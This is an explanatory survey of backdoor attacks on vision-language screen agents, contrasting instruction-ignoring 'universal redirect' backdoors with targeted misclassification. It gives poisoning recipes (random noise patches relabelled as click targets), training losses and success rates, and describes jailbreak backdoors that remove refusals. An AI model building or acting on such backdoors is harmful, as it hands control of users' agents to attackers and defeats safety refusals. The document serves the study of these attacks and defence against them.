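# Backdoors that make an AI agent ignore its instruction, compared with targeted misclassification

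## How backdoors work and how screen agents turn text into clicks

A backdoor is a behaviour hidden in a machine learning model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). When the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model does something that an attacker chose in advance. Otherwise it works as its owner expects. Most early research was on image classifiers, where the trigger changes the label, so that a picture of a boot is labelled "T-shirt". Researchers call this targeted misclassification.

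Companies now also ship models that operate phones and computers on a person's behalf. These models, called screen agents here and GUI agents in papers, take in screenshots and issue clicks, scrolls and typed text. An attacker can use a backdoor in a screen agent to control where it clicks, whatever the user asked for. NIST, the US standards institute, requires only "an adversary-selected behaviour" in its glossary definition of a *backdoor poisoning attack*, so the term covers both clicks and labels chosen by an attacker. Whether the two are really the same threat is harder to settle, and depends on how an ordinary backdoor works and how a screen agent turns a sentence into a point on the screen.

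### A backdoor in a digit reader

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means adding altered examples to the model's training data. Khan and Abusaqer (2026) tested about the simplest version of this attack in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*. They used MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. They stamped a small white square into the corner of some training images, relabelled those images as zeros, and trained three ordinary classifiers on the stamped and unstamped images together.

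The training itself was ordinary. Training adjusts a classifier's weights until its predictions match the labels. In this data, they match best if the classifier outputs zero whenever the white square is present and otherwise goes by the shape of the digit. The rule about the square is probably easier to learn, because the square always looks the same, while people write a seven in many ways.

Two numbers describe the result of a backdoor attack: clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger, and attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Khan and Abusaqer computed the attack success rate only on images whose true digit was not zero, because classifying a zero as zero is not evidence that the attack worked.

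Attack success ranged from 0.9667 to 1.0000 across all three classifiers, on the digits and on a companion set of clothing pictures. Accuracy on clean digits changed by at most 0.0115. One of the classifiers, a random forest, scored 0.9475 on 2,000 clean test images before any poisoning and 0.9480 after the lightest poisoning. The poisoned version got one more clean digit right, yet it classified every stamped digit as a zero. Cruder sabotage is far easier to notice. When the same researchers gave a fifth of the training digits random wrong labels, the accuracy of another classifier, logistic regression, fell from 0.9005 to 0.8300.

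These figures come from tests on tiny images with old-fashioned classifiers and a single random seed. They do not carry over exactly to large models, which sometimes fail to learn the trigger.

The attack success rate alone can hide such a failure, so *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoors in vision-language models (models that take in pictures and text together), measures the rate with and without the trigger. In one test, the backdoor was supposed to make LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model, comply with harmful requests. After poisoning with one image trigger, the model complied 32.3% of the time with the trigger, but it also complied 26.1% of the time without it, and an unpoisoned copy complied 35.6% of the time. The 32.3% is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor worked. The backdoor did work with a different image trigger, where the model complied 95.4% of the time with the trigger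 and 0.0% without it.

### Why tests on clean data miss it

A clean test set contains no triggers, so adding more clean tests will not expose the hidden rule. The defender does not know what the trigger is and cannot try every possibility. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists some of the forms it could take in an agent: a date, a language, a tool permission, a record in the agent's memory, or something spread over several turns of conversation. The defender also cannot review the weights the way a programmer reviews source code, because no mature method translates a suspicious pattern of weights into a statement of what the model will do. There may also be no known-clean copy for comparison.

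Screen agents with backdoors can also perform normally when the trigger is absent. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *IDEA*, planted five different backdoors in copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. On clean steps, the five copies chose the right action 85.6% to 86.8% of the time, against 85.8% for a copy without a backdoor. With the trigger on screen, the attacks succeeded 98.1% to 100% of the time. An organisation that downloaded one of these five models and checked its clean accuracy would have found nothing wrong. However, Kou and colleagues had decided beforehand that a backdoored copy should lose no more than two percentage points on clean steps, so the figures show what a careful attacker can achieve, and a less careful one might well cause a noticeable drop.

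### What a screen agent does in one step

A screen agent works in a loop. At each step it receives a screenshot, the user's task instruction and some history of its previous actions. It outputs an action type, such as "click", and usually a position. Typing, pressing a key and waiting need no position.

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for running the company's model Claude on a desktop, describes a click as the name of the action plus two numbers, the horizontal and vertical distances in pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot. The developer's software carries out the click and returns a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats. Claude can also issue several actions at once, such as click, type, then take a screenshot, in which case the typing happens before Claude receives another picture of the screen.

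A screen agent decides where to click by visual grounding, which means finding the place in an image that a piece of text describes. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes the simplest form, in which the model gets one fixed screenshot and one text query and predicts one point. This is hard partly because people describe the same button in many ways. In *BiGrounder*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave models four equivalent descriptions of each of 564 screen elements. For 17.4% of the elements, Qwen3-VL-4B found the right place with at least one description but missed it with another. Because even a model without a backdoor clicks in the wrong place fairly often, one wrong click is weak evidence of an attack.

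Developers build screen agents in two ways. In the end-to-end design, one model does everything. *Qwen-CUA* (Qwen Team and Xlang Lab, 2026) describes a current example, which receives only screenshots and outputs mouse and keyboard actions. It keeps up to 20 screenshots as visual history and scores 86.2 on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of everyday desktop tasks.

In the modular design, a planner chooses the next action and describes it in words, and a grounding model turns the words into coordinates. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the planner outputs "click(the red button)" and the grounding model returns "click(731, 244)".

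*OmegaUse* (2026) describes a shift towards end-to-end agents, partly because errors accumulate as they pass from one module to the next. But Nguyen and colleagues call the modular design common and build on it themselves, and *ClawGUI* (2026) describes pipelines that pair a grounding model with a proprietary planner. An agent's planner and grounding model can therefore come from different suppliers, and a user may have good reason to trust only one of them.

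### The two formulas

The modular design fits into two lines. The notation is that of Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VisualTrap*, a study of a backdoor in the grounding step, slightly simplified:

(A, D) = planner(I, T, H)

C = grounder(I, D)

In the first line, I is the current screenshot, T is the task instruction, and H is the interaction history. From these, the planner produces the action type A and D, a short text describing the element to find for this one action. In the second line, the grounder uses I and D to produce the coordinates C. The finished action is the pair (A, C).

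T does not appear in the second line because the grounder never receives the user's request. The only text it receives is the few words that the planner wrote for this step, and it has no history to check them against. Nguyen and colleagues set up their grounding model this way, giving it only the current screenshot and the written description of the action. This division of labour is sensible in ordinary use, since the grounder can find the search box without knowing why the user wants it. But the user's request can then affect the click position only through D, so if the grounder stops using D, the request has no influence on where the agent clicks.

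Real systems divide the work between the planner and the downstream model slightly differently. In the Android agent of Shi and colleagues, the planner provides only a hint about the action type, and the downstream model determines both the type and the position. The element description has the same role in either case.

For the end-to-end design a single line is enough:

(A, C) = agent(I, T, H)

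In this design, the task instruction reaches the model that picks the position, and there may be no written description of the element. The model still has to find things on a screen, but this visual grounding is an ability inside the whole model instead of a separate part, as it is in the other design. According to Ye and colleagues, both designs start from the same kind of grounding training, on examples that each contain a screenshot, a description and the correct coordinates.

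### One clean step

Suppose a user opens a shopping site and gives a modular agent the task instruction T, "find a laptop". The screenshot, I, shows the site's front page, with a logo, a search box, a row of categories and a grid of product pictures. The history H is empty.

The planner picks search as the quickest route. It outputs the action type A = click and the element description D = "the search box", but no coordinates. *DeskForge* (Gurbuz, Nassar and colleagues, 2026) includes the full prompt of a similar planner. That prompt forbids coordinates and requires the planner to identify its target by visible text, appearance and layout, as in "the Save button".

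The grounder receives the screenshot and the words "the search box" and returns a position, say C = (0.50, 0.10). The grounding models that Gurbuz and colleagues trained mostly give positions as fractions of the screen, so this point is halfway across and a tenth of the way down. On a 1,920 × 1,080 display, that is pixel (960, 108). The software clicks there, a cursor appears in the search box, and the planner receives a new screenshot. In the next step, the planner has the agent type "laptop".

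If D had been "the shopping basket icon", the grounder would have returned a different point for the same screenshot. The agent obeys its user because C depends on D, and this dependence is important in every attack that follows.

The second step relies on the first, because typed text goes to whichever field the last click selected. Gurbuz and colleagues show that one wrong click can cause harm even without an attacker. They compared runs in which two grounding models received the same screenshot and description from the same planner, and one of them clicked in the wrong place. In some runs the agent only got stuck. In others it deleted a neighbouring item, entered a value in the wrong field, or discarded the user's input by clicking the adjacent Cancel button. A planner can notice the mistake in the next screenshot and try to recover, but only after the click has happened.

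### The two things an attacker has to do

To hijack that laptop search, attackers need to get the backdoor into the model and the trigger onto the screen. These steps often happen months apart and require quite different kinds of access.

The first part takes place before anyone uses the agent. *SoK* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, lists three ways to plant a backdoor: poisoning the training data, putting malicious code in the training process, and changing the weights directly. The attacker might slip altered examples into a public dataset, or publish a model that others download and build on. This is the harder part, but the attacker has to do it only once for each model, however many agents people later build from it.

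The second step happens while the agent is running and can take very little effort. The attacker does not need to break into the user's computer, because a screenshot captures whatever is on display, including material from strangers. Ye and colleagues suggest placing a trigger in product covers, personal avatars, video thumbnails or websites that the attacker owns. On the shopping site, any seller who can upload a product picture can control some of the pixels the agent sees.

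The attack works only if the grounder has the backdoor and the trigger appears on the screen. Without the trigger, a backdoored grounder still finds search boxes as usual. The seller's picture, which contains the trigger, affects a grounder without the backdoor no differently from any other picture of a laptop.

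## What "targeted" and "universal" mean

In papers on backdoors, "targeted" describes the output the attacker wants and "universal" describes how widely the trigger works, so one backdoor can be both. "Universal" has at least four senses in this literature, and only one of them means that the model ignores what the user asked for.

### The altered stop sign

The best-known example of targeted misclassification is a stop sign with a sticker on it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes backdoors in networks that find traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and classify them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower.

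With each sticker, the backdoored network classified more than 90% of the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on ordinary signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. Gu and colleagues then put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

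Their formal definition is broader than this example. For every input x that contains the trigger, the backdoored network outputs l(x), a label that differs from the one an honestly trained network would give. The attacker chooses l(x) exactly in a targeted attack, but accepts any wrong label in an untargeted one. Gu and colleagues also tested an untargeted attack by training a network to give stickered signs a random wrong label. It classified only 1.3% of signs with a yellow sticker correctly, compared with 82.0% for a network without the backdoor.

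The opposite of "targeted" is "untargeted", and the definition of a targeted attack already contains the words "for every". The definition also allows different labels for different inputs. In one of the digit tests in *BadNets*, the attacker specified a label for each digit instead of a single target label for all of them. The trigger made the network label each digit as the next one up, so that a 3 was labeled as a 4, and this worked more than 99% of the time.

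### Triggers that work on every picture

Gu and colleagues reported the speed-limit attack only on stop signs, so it is unclear whether the same sticker would also make the model classify a warning sign as a speed limit. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) calls a backdoor source-agnostic if it works on triggered images of every class, and source-specific if it works only on those of certain classes. In its source-specific example, a face recognition system identifies a crooked system administrator as the CEO when the trigger is present, but still recognises everyone else correctly, even when they carry the same trigger.

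Backdoors tend to affect classes beyond the one the attacker poisoned. Tang and colleagues added a trigger to traffic sign images from a single class and gave them the attacker's label. The trained network then gave that label to 99.6% of triggered images from that class, but also to 54.6% of triggered images across all classes. With poisoned images from ten classes, the share across all classes rose to 95.8%. Most of the rise came from using more classes, since the same number of poisoned images from one class raised the share to only 67.1%.

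Even the network poisoned with a single class gave the attacker's label to 98.7% of triggered images that showed no traffic sign. It had apparently learned to treat the trigger alone as a cue for that label. Unlike an unrelated image, a real sign presumably competes with that cue.

To make a backdoor source-specific, the attacker also has to train the network to ignore the trigger on images from other classes. When Tang and colleagues included correctly labelled counterexamples for this purpose, the trigger worked on 97% of images from the chosen class but still worked on 12.1% of those from other classes.

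Source-agnostic and source-specific backdoors are both targeted, because the attacker chooses the label in each. They differ in how many images the trigger works on, which is close to an older meaning of "universal". *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) used the word for a faint pattern that makes a classifier mislabel most natural photographs. This is not a backdoor, because nobody has tampered with the classifier's weights. The pattern is universal because it does not depend on the photograph, and untargeted because the attacker does not choose the new label.

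### Four things a trigger can be universal over

For a model that takes in text as well as a picture, saying that a trigger works "on everything" is too vague. Let f be the backdoored model, I a picture, δ the trigger, and I + δ the same picture with the trigger in it. X is the text, which is the task instruction T in an end-to-end screen agent or the element description D in a separate grounder. The output that the attacker wants for the picture with the trigger is g(I + δ), like l(x) in the definition of Gu and colleagues.

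A trigger is universal over images if it works in any picture while the text stays the same:

for every I: f(I + δ, X) = g(I + δ)

For example, a backdoored digit classifier labels every digit with a white square in the corner as a zero. The classifier takes no text, so X isn't needed here. With a source-specific backdoor, the statement is true only for pictures of certain classes.

Universality over instructions holds the picture still and varies the text:

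for every X: f(I + δ, X) = g(I + δ)

For example, with the trigger present, the agent clicks the same product picture whether the description is "the search box" or "the shopping basket icon". X appears only on the left of the equals sign, which is what it means to ignore the instruction. Without the trigger, the two descriptions should lead to different clicks. If they don't, the model was already ignoring its text and the backdoor changed nothing.

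Universality over targets needs a different trigger for each target:

for every target y there is a trigger δ(y) such that f(I + δ(y), X) = y

For example, one pattern makes the model classify a photograph as "cat", and another makes it classify the same photograph as "lorry". The trigger has to change with the target, because each combination of picture, trigger and text can have only one intended output.

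*Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea from labels to whole captions. After training, the attacker can pick a caption and compute a trigger that makes the model give that caption for any picture. The paper leaves the text prompt out of its notation because the method does not alter it, so the formula doesn't show whether the trigger works with other instructions. A trigger can also be universal across both targets and instructions. In *IAG* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker can direct a model to any object they name, "irrespective of the user query".

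The last sense concerns environments, such as phones, desktops and websites:

for every environment E and every I from E: f(I + δ, X) = g(I + δ)

A trigger that is universal over environments works, for example, both on a phone's home screen and in a desktop spreadsheet. Universality over images already implies this, because a desktop screenshot is an image. Stating it separately is still useful because an attacker may have training data from only some environments, and a high average success rate can hide an environment where the trigger fails. Ye and colleagues poisoned training data from phones and websites, and with one model the redirect still succeeded in 96.7% of desktop tests.

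"For every" is an idealisation in all four statements, because researchers test a finite sample and rarely reach 100% success. A high attack success rate supports a universal claim only about what varied in the test. If researchers ask a model the same question about a thousand triggered pictures, the result may be good evidence of universality over images, but it is no evidence of universality over instructions.

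### A classifier has no instruction to ignore

A digit reader takes only an image and always answers the same question, so in the notation above it is f(I), with no instruction X. An attacker can make it misread every image or steer it to any label, but an attack can be universal over instructions only if the model also takes text.

A model has an instruction to ignore only if one part of its input sets the task and another part supplies the material. A spam filter reads text but has no such instruction, because the text is what it classifies, like the picture in a digit reader.

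Models for visual question answering, which answer written questions about pictures, meet this condition. In *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) planted a backdoor that makes such a model answer "wallet" regardless of the picture or the rest of the question. Their best attacks succeeded more than 98% of the time. But the trigger had two parts, a patch in the picture and the word "consider" at the start of the question, and they trained the backdoor to stay inactive unless both were present.

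Here the answer does not depend on what the question asks, but the backdoor activates only when the question begins with "consider", so the attack is universal only over questions that begin with that word. A seller who controls only a product picture could not set off this backdoor, because the user would have to supply the word. The screen-agent backdoor in *Hidden Ghost Hand* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) similarly activates only when both the user's goal and the state of the interaction meet the attacker's conditions.

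### Fixed outputs and fixed rules

It is tempting to say that a backdoor which ignores the instruction has a "fixed output". This is accurate for the "wallet" backdoor once it is active. A fixed-output backdoor returns the same constant, c, whenever its trigger appears:

for every I and every X: f(I + δ, X) = c

A universal redirect follows a fixed rule, such as "click where the trigger is":

for every I and every X: f(I + δ, X) = g(I + δ)

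Kou and colleagues built backdoored agents with fixed and moving targets from the same open model. One clicks a fixed point whenever the trigger appears. Another follows an unchanging rule, which is to click the trigger itself, but they placed the trigger at random, "so the target changes with every screen".

The laptop search shows the difference. Suppose that the seller's picture contains the trigger and appears at (0.25, 0.60) on the shop's front page and at (0.70, 0.40) on the results page. The search box and the basket icon stay in the same places on both pages. Three grounders would then return these positions:

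| Page and description | No backdoor | Fixed click | Click on the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front page, "the search box" | (0.50, 0.10) | (0.95, 0.95) | (0.25, 0.60) |
| Front page, "the shopping basket icon" | (0.90, 0.10) | (0.95, 0.95) | (0.25, 0.60) |
| Results page, "the search box" | (0.50, 0.10) | (0.95, 0.95) | (0.70, 0.40) |
| Results page, "the shopping basket icon" | (0.90, 0.10) | (0.95, 0.95) | (0.70, 0.40) |

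Only the grounder without a backdoor responds to the description. The fixed click lands on whatever is in that corner, perhaps a chat button on one page and an empty margin on the next, while the click on the trigger lands on the seller's picture on both pages.

A fixed click is the limiting case of a redirect, in which the click doesn't depend on the screen either. The user has lost control of the click in both cases, because X is missing from the right-hand side of both formulas. Kou and colleagues therefore define the sign of an active backdoor by what controls the action, "not by a trigger's appearance or a fixed target action". A search of an agent's logs for repeated clicks on the same coordinates might find the fixed click, but would probably miss the redirect that follows the trigger.

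Clicking the trigger may be somewhat harder for a model to learn than making a fixed click. Kou and colleagues set aside 1,000 triggered steps per attack for testing detectors. On those steps, the fixed-click agent carried out the attacker's action 998 times and the trigger-clicking agent 908 times. One plausible reason is that the trigger-clicking agent has to find the trigger first.

A definition also has to specify which part of the output it covers. With a backdoored grounder in a modular agent, the final action is (A, g(I + δ)). The user's request can still affect the action type A, such as whether the agent clicks or scrolls, but not the click location g(I + δ).

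The reverse of a redirect is possible too. One of the backdoors in *BackdoorVLM*, which the benchmark calls perceptual hijack, makes the model treat every triggered picture as if it were a single picture, I*, that the attacker chose:

for every I and every X: f(I + δ, X) = f(I*, X)

The right-hand side now contains the user's text but not the user's picture. If the user asks what colour the car is, the model answers the question, but about a picture the user never supplied. With one image trigger, the attack worked 93.8% of the time on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The backdoor is universal over images, but the model still follows its instructions.

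### Hard cases

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, planted a trigger word in language models that had learned to refuse harmful requests. Adding the word to a prompt makes the model comply. They compare the trigger to a "universal sudo command", after the Unix command that runs a program with administrator rights. They contrast it with earlier backdoors that worked only for particular prompts or concepts.

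This trigger works with every instruction, but the model still follows each one. The trigger removes the refusal, so if the attacker asks for a phishing email, the model writes one, and a different harmful request gets a different answer. A universal redirect instead makes the model give the same output for every instruction on a given screen. The attacker's role also differs, because with a jailbreak backdoor the attacker types the prompt and wants the model to obey it.

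This breadth made the attack harder. With models of up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to mislabel about 5% of the human feedback for the backdoor to survive the whole training process. A smaller share was enough when Rando and Tramèr restricted the attack to a single harmful topic, such as murder.

*Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) uses "universal" to describe the range of target labels. The attacker can get an image classified as any of the classifier's classes by choosing the matching trigger at attack time. The paper calls this "many-to-many", in contrast to the usual "many-to-one" backdoor, which causes any image to be classified as one predetermined class. A many-to-one backdoor is non-universal in this sense, but it can count as universal in a paper that uses the word for the range of images an attack works on.

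On ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the attack by Schneider and colleagues reached an average success rate of 95.7% across all the target classes. They gave related classes related triggers, so that learning one trigger helped the classifier learn others. In a test with 6,000 classes, the average fell to 47.3%. Because the classifier takes no text, the attack can't make it ignore an instruction.

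A language model that prints gibberish is harder to classify, because its output is neither a constant nor an obvious rule. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce random text after a trigger phrase. The gibberish can differ each time, so no particular string is the target, but the probability of each possible output stays fixed. In an ideal version of the attack, these probabilities are the same for every prompt, so the backdoor is universal over text.

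The experiment supports this reading only in part. Souly and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly how surprising each piece of text is given what came before. With 250 or more poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and they count a rise of 50 as a successful attack. The increase shows that the text became incoherent, but not that the prompt had stopped influencing it entirely. The prompts were also passages for the model to continue and contained no explicit request. Still, the gibberish in the poisoned documents was random, so the models could not have learned a link between it and the preceding passage.

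The same researchers tested a second backdoor that switches the model from English to German. The trigger sets the language, but the prompt can still set the subject. As with the modular screen agent, whether the prompt has lost control depends on which part of the output you examine.

*SlowBA* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a screen agent that reasons at much greater length when a certain pop-up is on screen, and then ideally performs the same action it would have performed anyway. The attack is meant to change only how long the agent takes, so the action still depends on the instruction and the harm is lost time. In a test on a Chinese railway booking site, buying a ticket took 15.47 seconds with the pop-up and 8.98 seconds without it, which could matter when tickets sell out quickly.

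The trigger sometimes made the agent's actions less accurate. On web pages, it lengthened the response by 359%, and accuracy was 49.3% with the trigger against 63.1% without it. Accuracy hardly changed on the other two kinds of screen. On desktops it was 34.9% with the trigger and 33.2% without it, and on Android it was 36.2% with the trigger and 38.4% without it. By design, SlowBA is neither a misclassification attack nor a redirect, although it also caused a good number of wrong actions on web pages.

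The table compares these four cases with the agent that clicks on its trigger.

| Backdoor | What the trigger is meant to work across | What the trigger controls | Does the instruction still matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak word (Rando and Tramèr) | Instructions | Whether the model refuses | Yes, the model carries it out |
| Any-class triggers (Schneider and colleagues) | Images and target classes | The label | There is no instruction |
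| Gibberish phrase (Souly and colleagues) | Text prompts | The whole output | No, if the attack works perfectly |
| SlowBA (Li and colleagues) | Screens and instructions | The length of the reasoning | Yes, though accuracy fell on web pages |
| Click on the trigger (Kou and colleagues) | Screens and instructions | The position of the click | Not for the position |

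## How a model learns to ignore the text

The idea of a backdoor that makes a model click on the trigger comes from *VisualTrap*, in which Ye and colleagues called the effect "universal redirect behavior". A few thousand training examples in which the attacker alters everything except the text are enough to make the model disregard its text, without any rule telling it to do so.

### The altered examples

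Models learn visual grounding from examples that each contain a screenshot I, a description D of an element and the element's correct coordinates C. To poison an example, Ye and colleagues pasted a small patch of visual noise at a random place on the screenshot. They then replaced C with the patch's position, C_p, and left D unchanged.

For the front page of the shopping site, a clean example pairs "the search box" with (0.50, 0.10). If the patch is placed at (0.25, 0.60), the poisoned version pairs the same words with (0.25, 0.60), even though the search box is still in the screenshot. Another poisoned example might pair "the shopping basket icon" with (0.70, 0.85), the location of the patch in that screenshot.

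Because the patches are placed at random, the simplest rule that fits the poisoned examples is to click the patch. If the patch always sat in the same corner, the model could fit the examples by learning a single fixed click. If it always sat on the element in the description, the text and the trigger would agree, and training would not favor one over the other. Ye and colleagues also varied the phrasing of the grounding requests so that the model would not tie the trigger to particular wording.

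The attack takes place entirely during grounding training, so the attacker does not need the model's weights or knowledge of the finished agent's tasks.

### The training loss

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the answers in the data. In *VisualTrap* the loss has a clean term and a poisoned term. In the notation used so far, it is

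loss(θ) = − average of log P_θ(C | I, D) over the clean examples
− average of log P_θ(C_p | I + δ, D) over the poisoned examples

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and P_θ(C | I, D) is the probability that a model with those weights gives to C when its input is I and D. The logarithm penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The term for an example is about 0.1 if the model gives the listed answer a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01.

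The clean term is the ordinary grounding loss. It keeps the model good at finding search boxes, which also keeps the backdoor hidden. The poisoned term has the same form, but replaces I with the triggered screenshot I + δ and C with the trigger's position C_p.

The description D appears in both terms, so the model always receives it, and nothing in the formula makes the model ignore it. The model learns to do so because the answers in the poisoned examples are unrelated to the text.

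### Why ignoring the text is the easy lesson

Ye and colleagues write that the unchanged description forces the model to associate any description with the trigger's position. They do not analyse why this would be easy for a model to learn, so the argument here is inferred from how they built their data.

Suppose the shop's front page has twenty elements and the description in a clean example is equally likely to refer to any of them. A model that ignored the description could do no better than assign each element a probability of 1/20, which gives an average loss of 3.0. A model that used the description could bring the loss close to zero, so using it can reduce the average loss on clean examples by about 3.0.

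In a poisoned example, the answer is the position of the patch, which is visible in the screenshot, so the model can tell where to click without the text description. A model that ignores the description can bring the loss on these examples close to zero, and using the description can't lower it further.

The clean examples train the model to move its click when the description changes. On a triggered screenshot, the answer in the training data stays on the patch whatever the description, so moving the click with the description raises the loss. Training therefore pushes the model to ignore the text when the patch is present and to keep using it otherwise.

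The same point in the language of information theory is

value of the text = H(C | I) − H(C | I, D)

where H(C | I) is the uncertainty about the click for someone who has only the screenshot, and H(C | I, D) is the uncertainty that remains once they also have the description. For the twenty-element page the difference is log 20, or 3.0. For a poisoned screenshot both quantities are zero.

Robotics researchers have studied a similar shortcut that arises with no attacker at all. Their models take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, point out that a recorded demonstration contains many images and many movements but only one instruction, which encourages a model to rely on what is in the picture. *APT* (2026) gives a bound on how little such a model loses:

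loss with text ≤ loss without text ≤ loss with text + ε

In this bound, ε is an upper limit on how uncertain the instruction is once the picture is known. If a picture of a bottle on the table nearly always comes with the instruction "pick up the bottle", ε is small, and a model that ignores the instruction does almost as well as one that reads it. *APT* adds that the model that ignores the instruction is simpler, so training tends towards it. This last step seems reasonable, but the bound does not prove it.

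Poisoned screenshots have the same result for a different reason. The picture reveals the answer but not the description, since the patch can appear alongside any description. On those examples, the inequality holds with ε equal to zero.

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much robot models need the text by hiding the instruction from them. In three sets of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, each scene had only one task. On these sets, models without instructions succeeded 86.0% to 99.6% of the time, compared with 92.0% to 98.8% for models with instructions. In a fourth set, where the same scene could call for several tasks, the success rate was 9.8% without instructions and 97.4% with them.

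Clean grounding data resembles that fourth set, because one screenshot contains many things to click. The poisoned examples resemble the other three. A backdoored model trains on both kinds at once and uses the patch to tell them apart. But because Lian and colleagues hid the text, these tests show only where a model can do without it, not that a model given the text will ignore it.

There is also some evidence that models learn backdoors quickly. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tested nine attacks on image classifiers. In all nine, the loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones during the first few passes through the data, and the paper concludes that "the backdoor task is much easier than the clean task". *BackdoorBench* (2024) found the same pattern in most cases, but in some BadNets cases the model learned the poisoned examples more slowly than the clean ones and still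 ended up with a reliable backdoor. Neither result settles how fast a model learns a redirect, because finding a moving patch differs from giving a label.

A source-specific backdoor is harder to learn because the model must also learn from correctly labelled counterexamples when not to fire. *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) describes a trade-off in which adding more counterexamples makes the backdoor fire less often on unintended inputs, but also gradually less often on intended ones.

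The equivalent for a screen agent would be a redirect that works only when the description is, say, "the pay button". The training data would then also need triggered screenshots with other descriptions, for which the correct answer is still the element described. The model would have to use the text, because the redirect would depend on both the trigger and the description. Kou and colleagues did something similar for one of their five backdoors. To keep it responsive to changes in the instruction, they added triggered examples in which the model had to follow a different instruction correctly.

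None of these studies compared a universal redirect with an instruction-dependent one trained on the same data. So the argument is a reason to expect that ignoring the text is easier, but these studies don't show how much easier.

### How often the redirect worked

Ye and colleagues planted the backdoor in the 2-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL, an open vision-language model from 2024. Their training set had about 65,500 grounding examples, and they poisoned 10% of them. They tested the models on ScreenSpot, a benchmark with more than 1,200 instructions and more than 600 screenshots from phones, desktops and websites.

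On triggered screenshots, the poisoned 2B model returned the trigger's position 94.1% of the time and the poisoned 7B model 94.8%. Unpoisoned copies did so 3.3% and 2.0% of the time, presumably by accident. Poisoning barely changed accuracy on clean screenshots, which went from 71.0% to 71.6% for the 2B model and from 79.0% to 78.7% for the 7B model. Because the benchmark varies the text as well as the picture, these figures are evidence that the backdoor works across different instructions, at least for short, descriptive ones like these.

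The backdoor largely survives when the model is fine-tuned into an agent. For the end-to-end design, Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned models on trigger-free data from two collections of recorded tasks, AITW for Android phones and Mind2Web for websites. The 2B agents still went to the trigger 72.5% to 75.0% of the time on phones and 90.9% to 94.0% on websites. The 7B agents did so 86.0% to 91.4% of the time on phones and 97.0% to 98.4% on websites.

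The text also changed, from element descriptions such as "the search box" during poisoning to whole task instructions and a history of earlier actions in the finished agent. The redirect still worked, which suggests that it did not depend on one type of text.

In the modular design, GPT-4o, which had not been tampered with, did the planning, and the poisoned model did only the grounding, with no further training. On OmniACT, a benchmark of web and desktop tasks, the attack succeeded on 82.2% (2B) and 87.5% (7B) of web tests, but on only 39.0% and 41.6% of desktop tests. The clean planner therefore offered little protection on the web tasks.

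Ye and colleagues suspect that the desktop result is weaker because those screenshots have a much higher resolution. Models shrink large images to fit a size limit, which distorts a small patch. This explanation fits their other results. The attack worked about 97% of the time with both models on ScreenSpot's desktop images, so the desktop setting itself is evidently not the obstacle. Still, the redirect works less consistently across environments than the ScreenSpot figures alone would suggest.

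The table gives attack success rates in percent, first for the 2B model and then for the 7B model. The last two columns are for models in which Ye and colleagues poisoned only one part.

| Test | No poison | Whole model | Vision part only | Language part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot, average | 3.3 / 2.0 | 94.1 / 94.8 | 93.8 / 95.9 | 77.2 / 88.4 |
| AITW, web shopping | 3.1 / 2.6 | 72.5 / 86.0 | 74.3 / 82.5 | 16.8 / 50.0 |
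| AITW, installing apps | 0.0 / 0.8 | 75.0 / 91.4 | 75.4 / 90.7 | 8.8 / 60.9 |
| Mind2Web, "Domain" subset | 5.3 / 5.7 | 93.3 / 98.4 | 91.5 / 98.1 | 53.0 / 82.9 |
| Mind2Web, "Task" subset | 4.3 / 5.7 | 94.0 / 98.0 | 90.1 / 98.6 | 20.0 / 79.3 |
| Mind2Web, "Website" subset | 6.1 / 5.7 | 90.9 / 97.0 | 84.2 / 97.2 | 14.3 / 79.1 |
| OmniACT, web | 8.5 / 6.5 | 82.2 / 87.5 | 85.5 / 83.7 | 37.6 / 56.6 |
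| OmniACT, desktop | 5.3 / 5.5 | 39.0 / 41.6 | 38.5 / 39.0 | 20.3 / 24.1 |

### Why poison in the vision part lasts

A vision-language model has a vision part, which turns the screenshot into numerical features, and a language part, which combines those features with the text and produces the answer. Ye and colleagues poisoned one part at a time by freezing the weights of the other.

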